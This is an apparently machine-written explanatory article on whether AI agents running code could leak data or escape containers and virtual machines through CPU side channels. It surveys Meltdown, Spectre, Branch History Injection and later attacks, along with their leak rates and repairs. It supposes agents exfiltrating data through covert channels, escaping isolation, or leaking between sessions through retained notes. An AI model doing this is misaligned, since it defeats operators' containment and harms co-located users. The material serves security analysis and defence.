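# Can capable AI agents leak data or escape through hardware side channels beneath process isolation?

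## What process isolation separates and what the hardware still shares

Process isolation stops one program on a computer from reading or changing another program's memory. The operating system sets it up, and the processor enforces it by checking memory accesses as they happen. Cloud companies rely on process isolation, and on containers and virtual machines, which build on it, to run different customers' programs on the same physical computer.

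Process isolation restricts what programs may do in software, but it does not cover the parts of the processor that programs share, such as the caches, which hold copies of recently used data. One program's activity changes the state of those parts, and another program can sometimes detect the change by timing its own work. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly read data this way across the boundaries of processes, containers and virtual machines. Operators now use the same boundaries to isolate AI agents, which are language models that write and run code to carry out tasks. Whether such an agent could also read data this way depends first on what each boundary separates.

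### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, maintains tables that map each process's addresses to locations in the memory chips, so the same address in two processes normally leads to two different locations. A process must use a system call to request a file or network connection from the kernel. If it tries to read an address that is not marked as accessible in its tables, the processor raises a fault, and the kernel usually ends the program.

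Two processes on one machine still share the kernel and the hardware. They may take turns on a processor core, the unit that executes instructions, or run on it at the same time as two threads, which is called simultaneous multithreading (SMT). *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual layout on Intel processors, where each core has two small, fast caches of its own and all cores share a larger third one. Programs on the same core therefore share all three caches. They also share the core's branch predictor, which guesses which instruction comes next from a record of earlier ones. Programs on different cores share less, but they still share the third cache and main memory.

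A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. Linux restricts that view with namespaces, which give processes what looks like their own copy of a system-wide resource. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, covering process numbers, user identities, mounted file systems, network devices, clocks, host names, channels for messages between processes, and the hierarchy Linux uses to ration resources. None of them covers caches, cores or branch predictors. A container also has no kernel of its own. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that the package that becomes a container should hold only the application and the libraries it needs, and the host's kernel supplies the rest. The processor runs a program in a container the same way it runs any other process.

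A virtual machine, or guest, is a simulated computer with its own kernel. It runs on a physical computer, the host, under the control of software called the hypervisor. A program inside the guest makes its system calls to the guest's kernel, which works with simulated disks and network cards. An attacker who exploits a bug in that kernel takes over only the guest. For speed, however, most of the guest's instructions run directly on the host's processor core rather than on a simulated one.

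| Arrangement | What each program has to itself | What two neighbours still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Its own memory addresses | Kernel, memory chips, last-level cache; also the core, its caches and its branch predictor if they run on the same core |
| Container | Its own memory addresses, plus its own view of files, users, network and process numbers | The same as two processes |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and simulated devices | Hypervisor, memory chips and, depending on the operator's placement, caches and cores |

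The last entry depends a good deal on the operator. Under the policy in AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, two customers' virtual machines never share the smallest caches, and each has dedicated cores for as long as it runs, except on the cheaper "burstable" types. They may still share the third-level cache, depending on the processor's design and the size of the rented machine.

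The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* groups protections against processor flaws under five headings: user program to kernel, user program to user program, guest to host, guest to guest, and thread to thread on one core. Containers have no heading of their own, which fits the fact that they are processes. The headings are not fully separate because, as the documentation explains, the kernel maps all of the machine's physical memory, so a flaw that exposes kernel memory to a program can expose every other program's memory too. To protect programs from each other, an administrator must also protect the kernel from them.

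These problems remain even in carefully built software. The seL4 kernel has machine-checked proofs that it enforces confidentiality, but the proofs do not cover timing. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018), which builds its own defences on seL4, describes the separation of programs in memory as a solved problem because of these proofs, but calls timing a fundamental problem without a comprehensive solution.

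### How a single bit gets out

Reading a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, according to Kocher and colleagues, and a cache helps avoid that wait. When a program reads from memory, the cache keeps a copy of the surrounding block, called a line, which is typically 64 or 128 bytes long. Reading that line again is fast while it remains in the cache. Because the cache is small, new lines replace old ones, and reading a replaced line is slow again. A program ordinarily can't inspect the cache directly, but it can tell whether a line was cached by timing its own reads.

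Suppose a hospital program holds one secret bit, the result of a patient's test. Memory also contains a table with two entries, A and B, which any program on the machine may read. The hospital program looks up A if the test was positive and B if it was negative, then erases its working data and prints nothing. The entry it looked up is still in the cache, so another program can time a read of each entry, see which is faster, and learn the test result without reading the memory that held it.

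The two programs do not need to share a table. Ge and colleagues describe the more general form, in which the neighbour fills part of the cache with its own data and later finds some of it slow to read because the other program's activity pushed it out.

*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) puts the same idea mathematically. It separates a computer's visible state, which instructions can read, from the hidden state that the hardware maintains to run faster. Many hidden states can correspond to one visible state. In the paper's model, a program receives a 0 or a 1 and then erases it, so that both inputs end in the same visible state but in different hidden states. Any clock whose speed relative to the program's progress depends on the hidden state can tell the two apart. The argument doesn't require a defective chip or any randomness, so the researchers, who were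 then working on the security of Google's Chrome browser, concluded that such channels come with optimisation itself. Taking clocks away from programs would close the channels in principle, but Ge and colleagues judge that infeasible except in extremely constrained settings.

Real measurements are messier than the hospital example, because the neighbour has to measure at the right moment and other activity on the machine also disturbs the cache. For a long time, the trick could also expose a secret only if the victim's program actually did something that depended on it, so data that merely sat in memory seemed safe. Timing attacks on encryption date back to at least 1996, and Mcilroy and colleagues recount that people saw them mostly as a problem for encryption and similar code, which programmers could rewrite carefully.

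Transient execution removed that limit. A program often has to choose between two paths based on a value that has not yet arrived from memory. Instead of waiting, the processor saves a checkpoint, predicts which path the program will take and continues along it. This saves time when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, the processor restores the checkpoint and discards the results. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "transient execution" for any instructions that a processor starts and then throws away, whether after a wrong prediction or after a fault. Any line that those instructions brought into the cache stays there after their results are discarded.

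If the hospital program checks a caller's permission before it reads a test result, and the processor executes every step strictly in order, the program refuses a caller without permission and never reads the bit. But the processor may predict that the check will succeed, read the bit and begin the lookup of A or B before the check has finished. When the check fails, the processor discards this work and the program refuses the caller, but the entry stays in the cache. The neighbour can then learn a bit that the program, by its own rules, never used, and can repeat the process to learn the next one. Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, were the first attacks of this kind.

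Processor designers took care to undo every effect of a wrong guess that a program could see. Kocher and colleagues observe that people had therefore assumed wrong guesses did not affect security.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The underlying question is much older than these processors. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. Access controls can stop the service from reading anything beyond what the customer hands over, but Lampson asks whether anything can stop it from passing that data to the service's owner. He called this the confinement problem, and pointed out that a leak is harder to detect than an ordinary malfunction because it generally leaves no sign, such as a wrong answer, for the customer to notice.

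Lampson lists several ways the service could leak the data. It could write the data into a file its owner can read, send the owner a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also hold a file open or leave it closed, which a second program could read as a 1 or a 0 by trying to open the file. Or it could vary how heavily it loads the machine while a second program monitors the machine's speed. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson noted that suitable encoding would get the message through reliably however small the effect, as long as it was not zero.

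Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes that were never intended to carry information, such as the load on the system. A program could be confined by forbidding it to call any other program, including the operating system, but he dismissed this as "quite impractical". He proposed instead that the operating system control what an observer could see, by slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity, though he expected this might take a lot of resources. A customer willing to tolerate some leakage could just limit how much information the channels carry. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that system designers could close the other routes with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Chip makers and cloud companies still face roughly the same tradeoff between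 leakage and performance fifty years later.

Later researchers distinguish two uses of the same physical effect. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to exchange messages the rules forbid. For example, one deliberately disturbs the cache and the other measures the disturbance. In a side channel, the sender is a victim, like the hospital program, that leaks data through its normal operation. Ge and colleagues point out that a covert channel is the worst case for the amount of data that can pass, because the sender can make its signal as clear as the hardware allows. A side channel is harder to read, but security engineers traditionally worried about it more because it needs no accomplice.

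Spectre blurred the distinction between side channels and covert channels. The victim leaks data unwittingly, as in a side channel, but the attacker causes it to send that data through instructions that the processor executes speculatively and then discards, much as a sender would in a covert channel. Ge and colleagues concluded from this that a covert channel deserves attention even where nobody has found a corresponding side channel.

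The distinction between side channels and covert channels still matters for defence. A virtual machine in a public cloud can usually reach the internet, so its tenant doesn't need a covert channel to send out data it already holds, and the cloud company concentrates on side channels between customers. An operator who cuts a program off from the network to stop it from sending data out faces Lampson's original problem, because the program could still leak data through a covert channel.

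### Leaking and escaping

An AI agent might break one of these boundaries by leaking data or by escaping. It leaks data when it reads what it should not have through a side channel, or sends out what it should keep through a covert channel. It escapes when it acts outside the boundary, for instance by running commands on the host or altering another customer's files. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation uses "escape" in this sense for a process that gets out of its container through a flaw in the host's kernel or in the software that runs containers, and can then affect the kernel.

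Reading memory does not by itself amount to an escape. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (who can read data) from integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working), and the 2018 attacks breach confidentiality. The software company Red Hat publishes its own severity scores for Meltdown alongside those of the US National Vulnerability Database. The two sets of scores differ on how complex the attack is, but both rate its impact on confidentiality as high and on integrity and availability as none. A program that reads all of the kernel's memory through the cache has not changed that memory, so the kernel still blocks the same requests as before.

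Leaked data may still matter a great deal, because memory holds passwords, encryption keys and the tokens that programs present to prove who they are. The *Security Model* for gVisor, a Google sandbox that puts a substitute kernel between a container and the host's kernel, warns that an attacker with access to privileged kernel data can often go on to gain full access to the system. But a stolen password gives control only if the attacker can reach a service that accepts it, so an operator who has failed to prevent the leak may still be able to block the password's use.

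According to the same document, any code running on a machine, "native, sandboxed, or virtualized", may be able to exploit its hardware side channels, and gVisor relies on the host to defend against such attacks. A substitute kernel makes escape through software bugs harder but offers little protection against leaks through a shared cache.

An ordinary cloud customer can also run any code it likes for months, but most customers' software arrives finished and does one job. An agent can program from inside the isolation boundary. It can write native code, which the processor executes directly, then run it, examine the result and revise it repeatedly for hours. Side-channel work largely requires this kind of trial and error, because the attacker has to find the right moment to measure and filter out the noise. Google Cloud's documentation already lists agents that generate and execute code,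 "often without supervision", among the workloads most exposed to security flaws, along with companies that let the public upload programs.

Native code has closer access to the hardware than a script in a web page does. Linux's developers write that the processor flaws they defend against have generally not proved exploitable from inside a browser's sandbox, and that the protections between program and kernel are mostly relevant where untrusted users may run unknown programs. They suggest that administrators who run no such programs consider turning those protections off to regain the lost speed. An operator who lets an agent compile and run its own code is routinely running unknown programs.

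In his 1973 paper, Lampson also assumed that a confined program could not retain anything between calls, because otherwise it could collect data and hand it over when its owner next called it. That was easy to arrange at the time. An agent that carries notes from one user's session into another's does not meet this condition, and it could leak what it had seen without a hardware channel.

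## Meltdown and Spectre, 2018

Meltdown and Spectre became public on 3 January 2018. Horn, a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, had reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm seven months earlier. Several other researchers found them independently. Horn (2018) described three variants of one problem, of which variants 1 and 2 are now called Spectre and variant 3 is called Meltdown.

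All three use transient execution to leave a trace of a secret in the cache. In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads memory it isn't allowed to access. In Spectre, the victim reads its own memory, as it is allowed to, and the attacker only influences when and where it reads. This difference explains most of what followed, including which repairs worked.

### How Meltdown read kernel memory

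Before 2018, operating systems usually listed the kernel's memory in every process's address tables and marked those entries as forbidden to the process. According to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), this saved time whenever the processor switched between a program and the kernel. The arrangement was safe as long as the processor enforced the marks.

The affected processors enforced it too late. When a program tried to read a kernel address, the processor fetched the value and let the next instructions start using it before the permission check took effect. The processor then discarded the work and raised a fault, but by then the value could have left a trace in the cache, as in the hospital example.

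Meltdown also exposed other programs' data, because the kernel maps all of the machine's memory. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found that the attack worked without restriction inside three container systems, including the widely used Docker. They confirmed this by reading the memory of a second user's container, which they also controlled.

The researchers reproduced Meltdown on twelve machines: nine laboratory computers, two rented cloud servers and a Samsung phone. All but the phone had Intel processors. The attack failed on AMD processors and on the other Arm-based cores they tried, although Arm acknowledged that one of its newer designs, the Cortex-A75, was vulnerable. In *Kernel Isolation*, Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018) report that most recent IBM and Apple processors are also vulnerable. They explain that AMD's chips also check permission late but don't let later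 instructions continue with the forbidden data.

### How Spectre makes a victim reveal its own data

Spectre does not need a late permission check, because it exploits the branch predictor instead.

Variant 1 uses a mispredicted bounds check. Suppose the hospital program keeps a list of 100 records and checks that each requested number is between 1 and 100. An attacker sends many valid requests, and the predictor learns that the check normally succeeds. The attacker then requests a number far outside the list. The processor may predict that this request is valid too and, before the check finishes, read whatever lies at that position in the program's memory.

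The attacker therefore needs a way to send requests to the victim, and the victim must contain code that uses the value in a way that reveals it. Horn had not found any such code already in the Linux kernel, so the demonstration used a Linux feature that let ordinary users give the kernel small programs to run.

Variant 2 uses a mispredicted jump target. Programs often work out a jump's destination as they run, and the processor guesses it from its record of earlier jumps. On the processors tested, one program's jumps could affect the processor's guesses for another program on the same core. An attacker could therefore train the predictor so that the victim briefly executed a fragment of its own code that it would never have run at that point. The victim's code doesn't need to contain a suitable bounds check, and it may be entirely correct.

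Kocher and colleagues used a test program to measure how reliably this form of Variant 2 worked. On one Intel laptop processor, they redirected the victim's jump 99.7% of the time, but they saw no effect when the attacking program ran on a different core from the victim.

Spectre affected far more processors than Meltdown. Kocher and colleagues found it on every processor they tested that executes instructions speculatively, including five generations of Intel chips, AMD's Ryzen and several Arm-based designs.

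### How fast the first attacks were

| Attack | What the attacker read | Processor | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Kernel memory already in the core's smallest cache | Intel Core i7-8700K | Up to 582 KB/s |
| Meltdown | Kernel memory in the third-level cache | Intel Core i7-6700K | 12.4 KB/s |
| Meltdown | Kernel memory not in any cache | Most machines tested | Under 10 bytes/s, or 3.2 KB/s after optimisation |
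| Spectre variant 1 | Other data in the same process | Intel Core i7-4650U | About 10 KB/s |
| Spectre variant 1 | Kernel memory, from an ordinary process | Intel Haswell generation | About 2,000 bytes/s (Horn); about 5,000 bytes/s (Kocher and colleagues) |
| Spectre variant 2 | Another process's memory | Intel Core i7-4650U | 41 bytes/s |
| Spectre variant 2 | The host's memory, from a virtual machine | Intel Xeon E5-1650 v3 | About 1,500 bytes/s (Horn); 1,809 bytes/s (Kocher and colleagues) |

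Meltdown's top speed of 582 KB/s applied only to data in a cache that holds a few tens of kilobytes. Most of a machine's memory is not in any cache at a given moment, and reading a gigabyte of it at 3.2 KB/s would take more than three days. On one Xeon server, Lipp and colleagues read 491 KB/s but got at least a tenth of the bytes wrong. A slower version of the attack, at 137 KB/s, produced no errors.

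The best-known Spectre figure, 10 KB/s, comes from a demonstration in which attacker and victim were parts of the same program, so no data crossed a process boundary. The attack between separate processes read 41 bytes per second from a victim program that the researchers had written for the purpose. At that rate, a megabyte takes almost seven hours to read, but a 32-byte encryption key takes less than a second. A slow leak can therefore be enough to steal a password or key, though the attacker may need much longer to find it than to read it.

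The attack from a virtual machine also took the most preparation. Horn needed full control of the guest's operating system and a particular version of the host's kernel. On a host with 64 GiB of memory, the attack needed 10 to 30 minutes of setup before it could read anything. Horn's early attempts to redirect the kernel's jumps succeeded less than 1% of the time, and to improve on that he had to work out undocumented details of Intel's predictor by experiment. Meltdown, by contrast, required no special privileges and did not depend on any software bug.

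### The first repairs

**Separate kernel page tables.** The main fix for Meltdown removes almost all of the kernel from the page tables that the processor uses while an ordinary program runs, so a forbidden read from the program has no valid address to fetch from. When the program makes a system call, the processor switches to a second set of tables that includes the kernel. The Linux version is called kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), and Microsoft and Apple built their own versions for Windows and macOS.

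Researchers had designed this defense, called KAISER, before Meltdown's disclosure, to stop programs from using timing to discover where the kernel sits in memory. Lipp and colleagues tested it against Meltdown and found that it stopped the leak, except from the few kilobytes of memory that the processor needs to enter and leave the kernel. It does not protect against Spectre, because a Spectre victim reads memory that its own page tables allow it to read.

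The slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel. Gruss and colleagues report that database servers made the most kernel calls of the services studied at Netflix, about 50,000 per second on each processor. At that rate, their benchmark ran 2.6% slower, or 1.1% slower on processors that can keep address translations from several sets of tables at once. At more than 10 million calls per second, which they think no real application is likely to approach, it ran over 800% slower. Programs that mostly calculate and rarely call the kernel barely slowed down.

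Google's engineers proposed a compiler change called the retpoline to protect against Spectre variant 2. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, replaces each jump to a computed address with a sequence built around a return instruction. If the processor runs ahead on a guess, it stays in a harmless loop until the real destination is known. An attacker can still train the processor's branch predictor, but the protected jump no longer uses that training.

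Retpolines protect only recompiled code, so a single old library can remain exposed. They also assume that the processor predicts returns in a particular way. Some Intel processors could fall back on the ordinary jump predictor, so Intel updated their microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip, to prevent this. Each protected jump loses the speed benefit of prediction, so programs that make many such jumps slow down more. Kocher and colleagues give no separate figure for this slowdown.

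**Clearing the branch predictor.** Intel and AMD also added controls through microcode, including the indirect branch predictor barrier (IBPB). IBPB discards the predictor's stored jump targets, so a program that ran before the barrier cannot influence the predictions made for a program that runs after it. Programs running on the same core at the same time need a different control. IBPB also does not stop variant 1 or clear the caches.

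Kocher and colleagues put the slowdown from these controls at a few percent to a factor of four or more, depending on the processor and how widely the operating system applies them. Later attacks bypassed the variant 2 fixes. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) describes one that lets an unprivileged program read kernel memory with all current protections on.

**Coarser timers.** Browser makers made the clocks available to web pages less precise, so that a page would find it harder to tell a fast read from a slow one. Kocher and colleagues doubted how much this would achieve. Their own web-page demonstration had worked in Chrome, which already reduced its clock's precision, because the page could build a substitute clock. Browser makers then turned off the feature that made the substitute possible, which also impaired legitimate web applications that used it. A less precise clock adds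 noise, but an attacker can average the noise away by repeating the measurement, so the leak slows but may not stop. Kocher and colleagues give no performance figure for this fix either. Coarser timers offer no protection against native code, which can use the processor's own clock.

Administrators have never been entirely happy with the slowdown these repairs cause. In 2025, Ubuntu dropped a Spectre protection from software that runs calculations on Intel graphics processors and gained about 20% in speed, according to Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025). Security engineers at Intel and at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had agreed that the kernel's own protections made the extra one unnecessary.

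### Why new chips fixed Meltdown but not variant 1

Chip designers could repair Meltdown because the address tables already marked the memory as forbidden. The processor only had to stop later instructions from using the value when the permission check failed. AMD's chips already did this, which suggests that a processor can be fast without the flaw. Gruss and colleagues warned that other permission marks had similar problems that needed separate repairs. One of these problems was L1TF, also disclosed in 2018.

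Spectre variant 1 gives the processor's designer no memory-permission rule to enforce, because the victim program is allowed to read all of its own memory. The processor cannot distinguish a security check from any other comparison, or secret bytes from ordinary ones. Kocher and colleagues attribute Spectre to the combination of several widely used features rather than to a mistake in one component.

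A processor that never guessed would be safe from variant 1 but much slower. Programmers can prevent guessing in selected places by inserting an instruction that makes the processor wait for a check to finish. Canella and colleagues single out this repair for its very large slowdown. Because of that slowdown, programmers try to use it only where a wrong guess could expose data. They can also limit how far a wrong guess can reach by forcing the requested position to stay close to the list.

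Choosing which code to protect is hard. According to the Linux kernel documentation, variant 1 can affect any conditional check, despite its official name, "Bounds Check Bypass". Microsoft built a compiler option that protected only code matching known dangerous patterns, and Kocher and colleagues note that it missed many vulnerable cases. So the maintainers of each kernel, browser or library have to find and repair the vulnerable code themselves, and keep doing so as the code changes, even on new processors.

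### What Linux does between two ordinary processes

Linux can clear the branch predictor each time a core switches from one process to another, but by default it does not do so for ordinary programs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Speculation Control* describes some protections as "very expensive" and explains a system call that can apply them to selected processes only. An ordinary program must request the barrier that clears the predictor.

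*Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) found only one program that requested the barrier, Google Chrome. Programs that handle passwords and administrator rights, such as OpenSSH and sudo, did not. Linux uses the barrier automatically when its built-in hypervisor, KVM, switches between virtual processors, so two virtual machines get a protection that two ordinary processes normally lack. Processes in containers are ordinary processes in this respect, so an agent's code in a container could share branch predictor state with a neighbouring process on the same core unless the operator changes the setting or the neighbour has requested the barrier.

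There was some reason for this default, though it looks careless. Wikner believed that the 2024 attack was the first complete Spectre attack from one process to another against a real program rather than a toy victim. It came more than six years after the disclosure, which suggests that such attacks are difficult to build against real software, but it also showed that they are possible. On the Intel processors Wikner studied, even a program that had requested the barrier would have been exposed until Intel fixed a microcode bug in 2024.

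### Evidence of use outside the laboratory

Reports of malware using Meltdown and Spectre appeared within a month of the flaws' disclosure, when the testing organisation AV-Test had collected almost 140 related files. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, checked the claim on 2 February 2018 and reported that, according to AV-Test, most of the files were demonstrations rather than working malware. SecurityWeek later reported that somebody had uploaded Spectre exploits to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and that experts disagreed about whether this raised the risk. An upload shows that working code is circulating, but not that anyone has used it on a victim.

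The latest of these assessments, from about 2025, is by VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. VUSec wrote that after eight years of research, the security community still doubted how serious a threat such flaws pose in practice. None of the three accounts identifies a criminal group or state that has stolen data this way.

Sceptics can reasonably conclude that these attacks have stayed in the laboratory, though the usual reply is that a successful attack might leave no record. Lipp and colleagues point out that Meltdown needs only memory accesses and can run without entering the kernel, so a log of system calls would contain nothing unusual. The attack also leaves the victim's data unchanged. A company that later found someone had used a stolen password might never learn how the thief got it.

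That reply weakens the sceptics' argument but doesn't prove the opposite. A few careful attacks by a state could well have gone unnoticed. Widespread criminal use is harder to hide, because criminals who infect thousands of machines leave copies of their programs behind, and companies such as AV-Test collect them. Criminals also have easier methods, since someone who can already run a program on a machine will often find an unpatched software bug or a password in a file. In 2018, Canella and colleagues judged that the risk to most users was low and that the default protections were probably sufficient.

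The risk was low partly because few people could exploit these flaws. VUSec notes that understanding them takes expert knowledge of processor design and low-level software. If AI agents can easily supply that knowledge, the absence of known attacks since 2018 is a weaker guide to future risk.

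## Spectre repairs in the Linux kernel that containers share, 2022 to 2026

All the containers on a machine share a Linux kernel, so a program in one container that can read kernel memory can read every other container's data. Separate page tables stopped Meltdown attacks from reading kernel memory, but Spectre variant 2 has been much harder to prevent.

Because retpolines slow programs down, chip makers later built a lower-overhead repair for variant 2 into new processors. It separates the predictor's stored jump targets by privilege level, so the processor no longer uses targets learned from a user program to predict jumps in the kernel. Intel's version is called eIBRS, and Arm's is called CSV2. *Branch History Injection* (Barberis, Frigo and colleagues, 2022) reports that this isolation became the preferred defense in Linux, Windows and the common hypervisors on recent Intel processors.

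Between 2022 and 2026, researchers at three universities bypassed the isolation or closely related repairs six times, each time reading kernel memory from an ordinary program.

| Attack | Made public | Processor | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch History Injection | 2022 | Intel Core i7-10700K | 160 bytes/s |
| Native Branch History Injection, found with the tool InSpectre Gadget | 2024 | Recent Intel processors | 3.5 kB/s |
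| Training Solo | 2025 | Intel Lunar Lake | 1.7 KB/s |
| Training Solo, using an extra hardware flaw | 2025 | Intel 10th and 11th generation | 17 KB/s |
| Branch Privilege Injection | 2025 | Intel Raptor Cove | 5.6 KiB/s |
| TONTOU | August 2026 | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes/s |
| Branch Target Reuse | September 2026 | Intel, with Ubuntu 24.04 | 8 bytes/s |

### How predictor isolation failed

**Branch History Injection.** The same jump often goes to different places depending on what ran before it, so the predictor also uses a record of recent branches. eIBRS and CSV2 separated the stored targets but left this history shared, probably because it helps prediction. Every system call enters the kernel through the same few steps, so the calling program's history is the best clue to which kernel routine comes next. But a program can arrange its history to send the kernel's early jumps to a destination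 it chooses, as long as the kernel legitimately jumps there from somewhere.

Barberis and colleagues found the flaw on all five Intel processors with eIBRS that they tested, and on three Arm-based cores. The two AMD processors they tested were not vulnerable, nor was an older Intel chip on which Linux still used retpolines.

A steered jump leaks data only if it lands on code that leaves a secret in the cache. The researchers supplied that code themselves through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small user-written programs inside the kernel. They recommended returning to retpolines and blocking ordinary users from eBPF. The popular Linux distributions blocked that access. The kernel's developers did not add the history-clearing code that Intel had also suggested, because they considered eBPF the only known practical way to carry out the attack.

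That decision was safe only if the kernel contained no code of its own that an attacker could use. Intel's engineers had examined eight of the simplest candidates by hand and judged none of them exploitable. *InSpectre Gadget* (Wiebing, de Faveri Tron and colleagues, 2024) automated the search and found 1,511 fragments of the Linux kernel that could transmit a secret. An attack built from such fragments needed no eBPF and ran about twenty times faster than the 2022 attack. The paper also reports leaking 18 bytes per second from a 13th-generation Intel chip despite FineIBT, a stricter control on where the kernel's jumps may land. Distributions had not yet turned FineIBT on by default.

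Cristiano Giuffrida, one of the researchers, told IT Brew in *Linux systems running on Intel processors may be far more vulnerable* (2024) that the faster attack had recovered the hash of the root (Linux administrator) password in one minute. The hash is a scrambled form of the password against which an attacker can test guesses. Intel now recommends clearing the branch history at every entry to the kernel on older chips and using a hardware control to isolate that history on newer ones. Developers had avoided both measures partly because of the slowdown.

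*Training Solo* (Wiebing and Giuffrida, 2025) showed that even perfect isolation between user programs and the kernel would not stop every Spectre attack. Most people in the field had thought isolation would be enough once chip makers fixed its flaws. But the kernel's own branches also train the branch predictor, and a user program's requests to the kernel influence which of those branches run. An attacker can therefore use such requests to make the kernel mistrain the predictor against itself.

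The study covered seven Intel and two AMD processors. The attack did not work on the AMD chips or the oldest Intel one, because they do not run ahead on the kernel's computed jumps. On some of the other Intel chips, the researchers also found two hardware flaws that let jumps with a fixed destination create predictions for computed ones. The flaws persisted even with IBPB, the barrier that should clear the predictor, and so reopened the old attacks between processes and between virtual machines. Intel responded with microcode updates and a new instruction that acts as a barrier for branch history, and operating systems and hypervisors changed too.

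*Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) describes a flaw in how Intel isolated branch predictions. The processor labels each stored prediction with a privilege level, but it updates the predictor slightly after the branch has run. If a user program enters the kernel in between, the user program's prediction can get the kernel's label. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, found this race in all recent Intel processors and used it to read kernel memory on six generations of them, with Linux fully up to date. Intel fixed the flaw in microcode and reported no slowdown on standard benchmarks beyond normal variation in its own announcement, also titled *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025).

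Most of these repairs clean or separate the predictor shortly before the kernel uses it. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) showed that the gap matters even when it is only a few instructions long. Timers and devices constantly interrupt the processor, and if an interrupt falls inside the gap, the code that handles it can contaminate the predictor again.

They caused wrong predictions in the kernel on both Intel and AMD processors, but built a complete attack only on AMD's Zen 2, where it located the file that holds the root password hash in five of ten attempts. AMD released a patch, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (2026). Intel says in *TONTOU* (2026) that it has seen no real-world end-to-end attack on its processors and plans no further guidance.

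### Branch Target Reuse: predictions that outlive their code

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a script or small program into processor instructions while the software is running, places them in memory and later deletes them to make room for others. Browsers use one for the code in web pages, and the Linux kernel uses one for small filter programs.

When new code replaces old code in memory, the processor executes the new instructions but may keep branch predictions based on the old ones. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes a case in which the branch predictor has recorded that a certain jump leads to the start of program A. The compiler then deletes A and puts program B in the same memory, so A's old starting point now falls in the middle of B. At the next such jump, the processor may briefly execute code from that point until it works out the real destination. This can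 bypass a safety check at the start of B or cause the processor to read B's bytes as instructions that the compiler did not generate.

In Linux, A and B are both kernel code, so a barrier between user programs and the kernel doesn't help. The attack resembles Training Solo in this respect.

The Linux attack used classic BPF, eBPF's simpler predecessor. Distributions closed eBPF to ordinary users after 2022 but left classic BPF open to them. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that the attack recovered the root password hash in three to five minutes on Ubuntu 24.04 in its default configuration. VUSec also bypassed a hardening setting for classic BPF filters that Linux leaves off by default.

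At 8 bytes per second, the attack would take almost four years to copy a gigabyte of memory, but it can read about 2,400 bytes in five minutes. That was enough to reach the hash because the kernel keeps records of which programs are running and where their memory is, and the researchers followed those records instead of searching blindly.

The demonstration was easier than a theft from a neighbouring container would be. The researchers first started a standard program that loads the root password hash, so they knew the secret was in memory and which process held it. A program in a container that did the same would normally load the container's own password file, not the host's, so it would have to look for a secret that another process was already using. The container's rules might also block a system call that the attack needs. An attacker who obtains a hash still has to guess the password,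 which is impractical if the password is long and random. But the attack could read arbitrary memory, including encryption keys and access tokens, which need no guessing.

VUSec also found the same weakness, with weaker results, in the JIT compilers of Firefox and GraalVM. Intel processors kept old predictions after SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, deleted and replaced code. VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second but did not build a complete attack from a web page. Firefox had not fully deployed site isolation, which puts different websites in different processes, so another tab's data could be in the same process as a malicious page. According to OpenNET, Mozilla treats site isolation as its main protection against such leaks.

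GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, has a sandbox for untrusted code. Its strictest mode adjusts every memory address the code uses so that accesses stay inside the sandbox even when the processor guesses wrong. The researchers got the processor to jump past that adjustment. They could not turn this into a leak, because GraalVM's own compilation and memory clean-up overwrote the old predictions too soon. VUSec doubts that this obstacle is fundamental. Oracle did not rely on it and changed GraalVM to place generated code at random locations, which makes it harder to put new code where an old prediction points.

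The Linux kernel now runs the IBPB barrier on all cores when a new filter takes over memory in which an earlier one ran. Because the barrier is slow, the kernel also tries to avoid reusing such memory. It skips the barrier where retpolines already protect the jump into the filter, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026), which lists the flaw as medium severity, at 5.5 out of 10. VUSec reports that the hardware makers declined to change their processors, saying that IBPB already exists and software should use it.

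The barrier is active only on x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make. According to *CVE-2026-64508*, the kernel's entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, other processor families can add their own flush, but by default the kernel does nothing at that point. OpenNET lists Arm processors among those affected, though the working attack ran on Intel.

Linux merged the fix in early July 2026, nearly three months before VUSec published the attack on 29 September. On 29 July, Pawan Gupta, an engineer at Intel, told the maintainers of Linux distributions in *Backports available* (2026) that versions of the fix for older kernels were ready. Operators who update promptly probably had the fix before they heard of the flaw. But in a public description of the fix dated 25 July, the developers stated plainly that a new program could inherit predictions from an old one in the same memory. A careful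 reader of kernel announcements could therefore have learned of the flaw two months before VUSec published the attack, while slower operators were still exposed.

### A sandboxing tool as the way in

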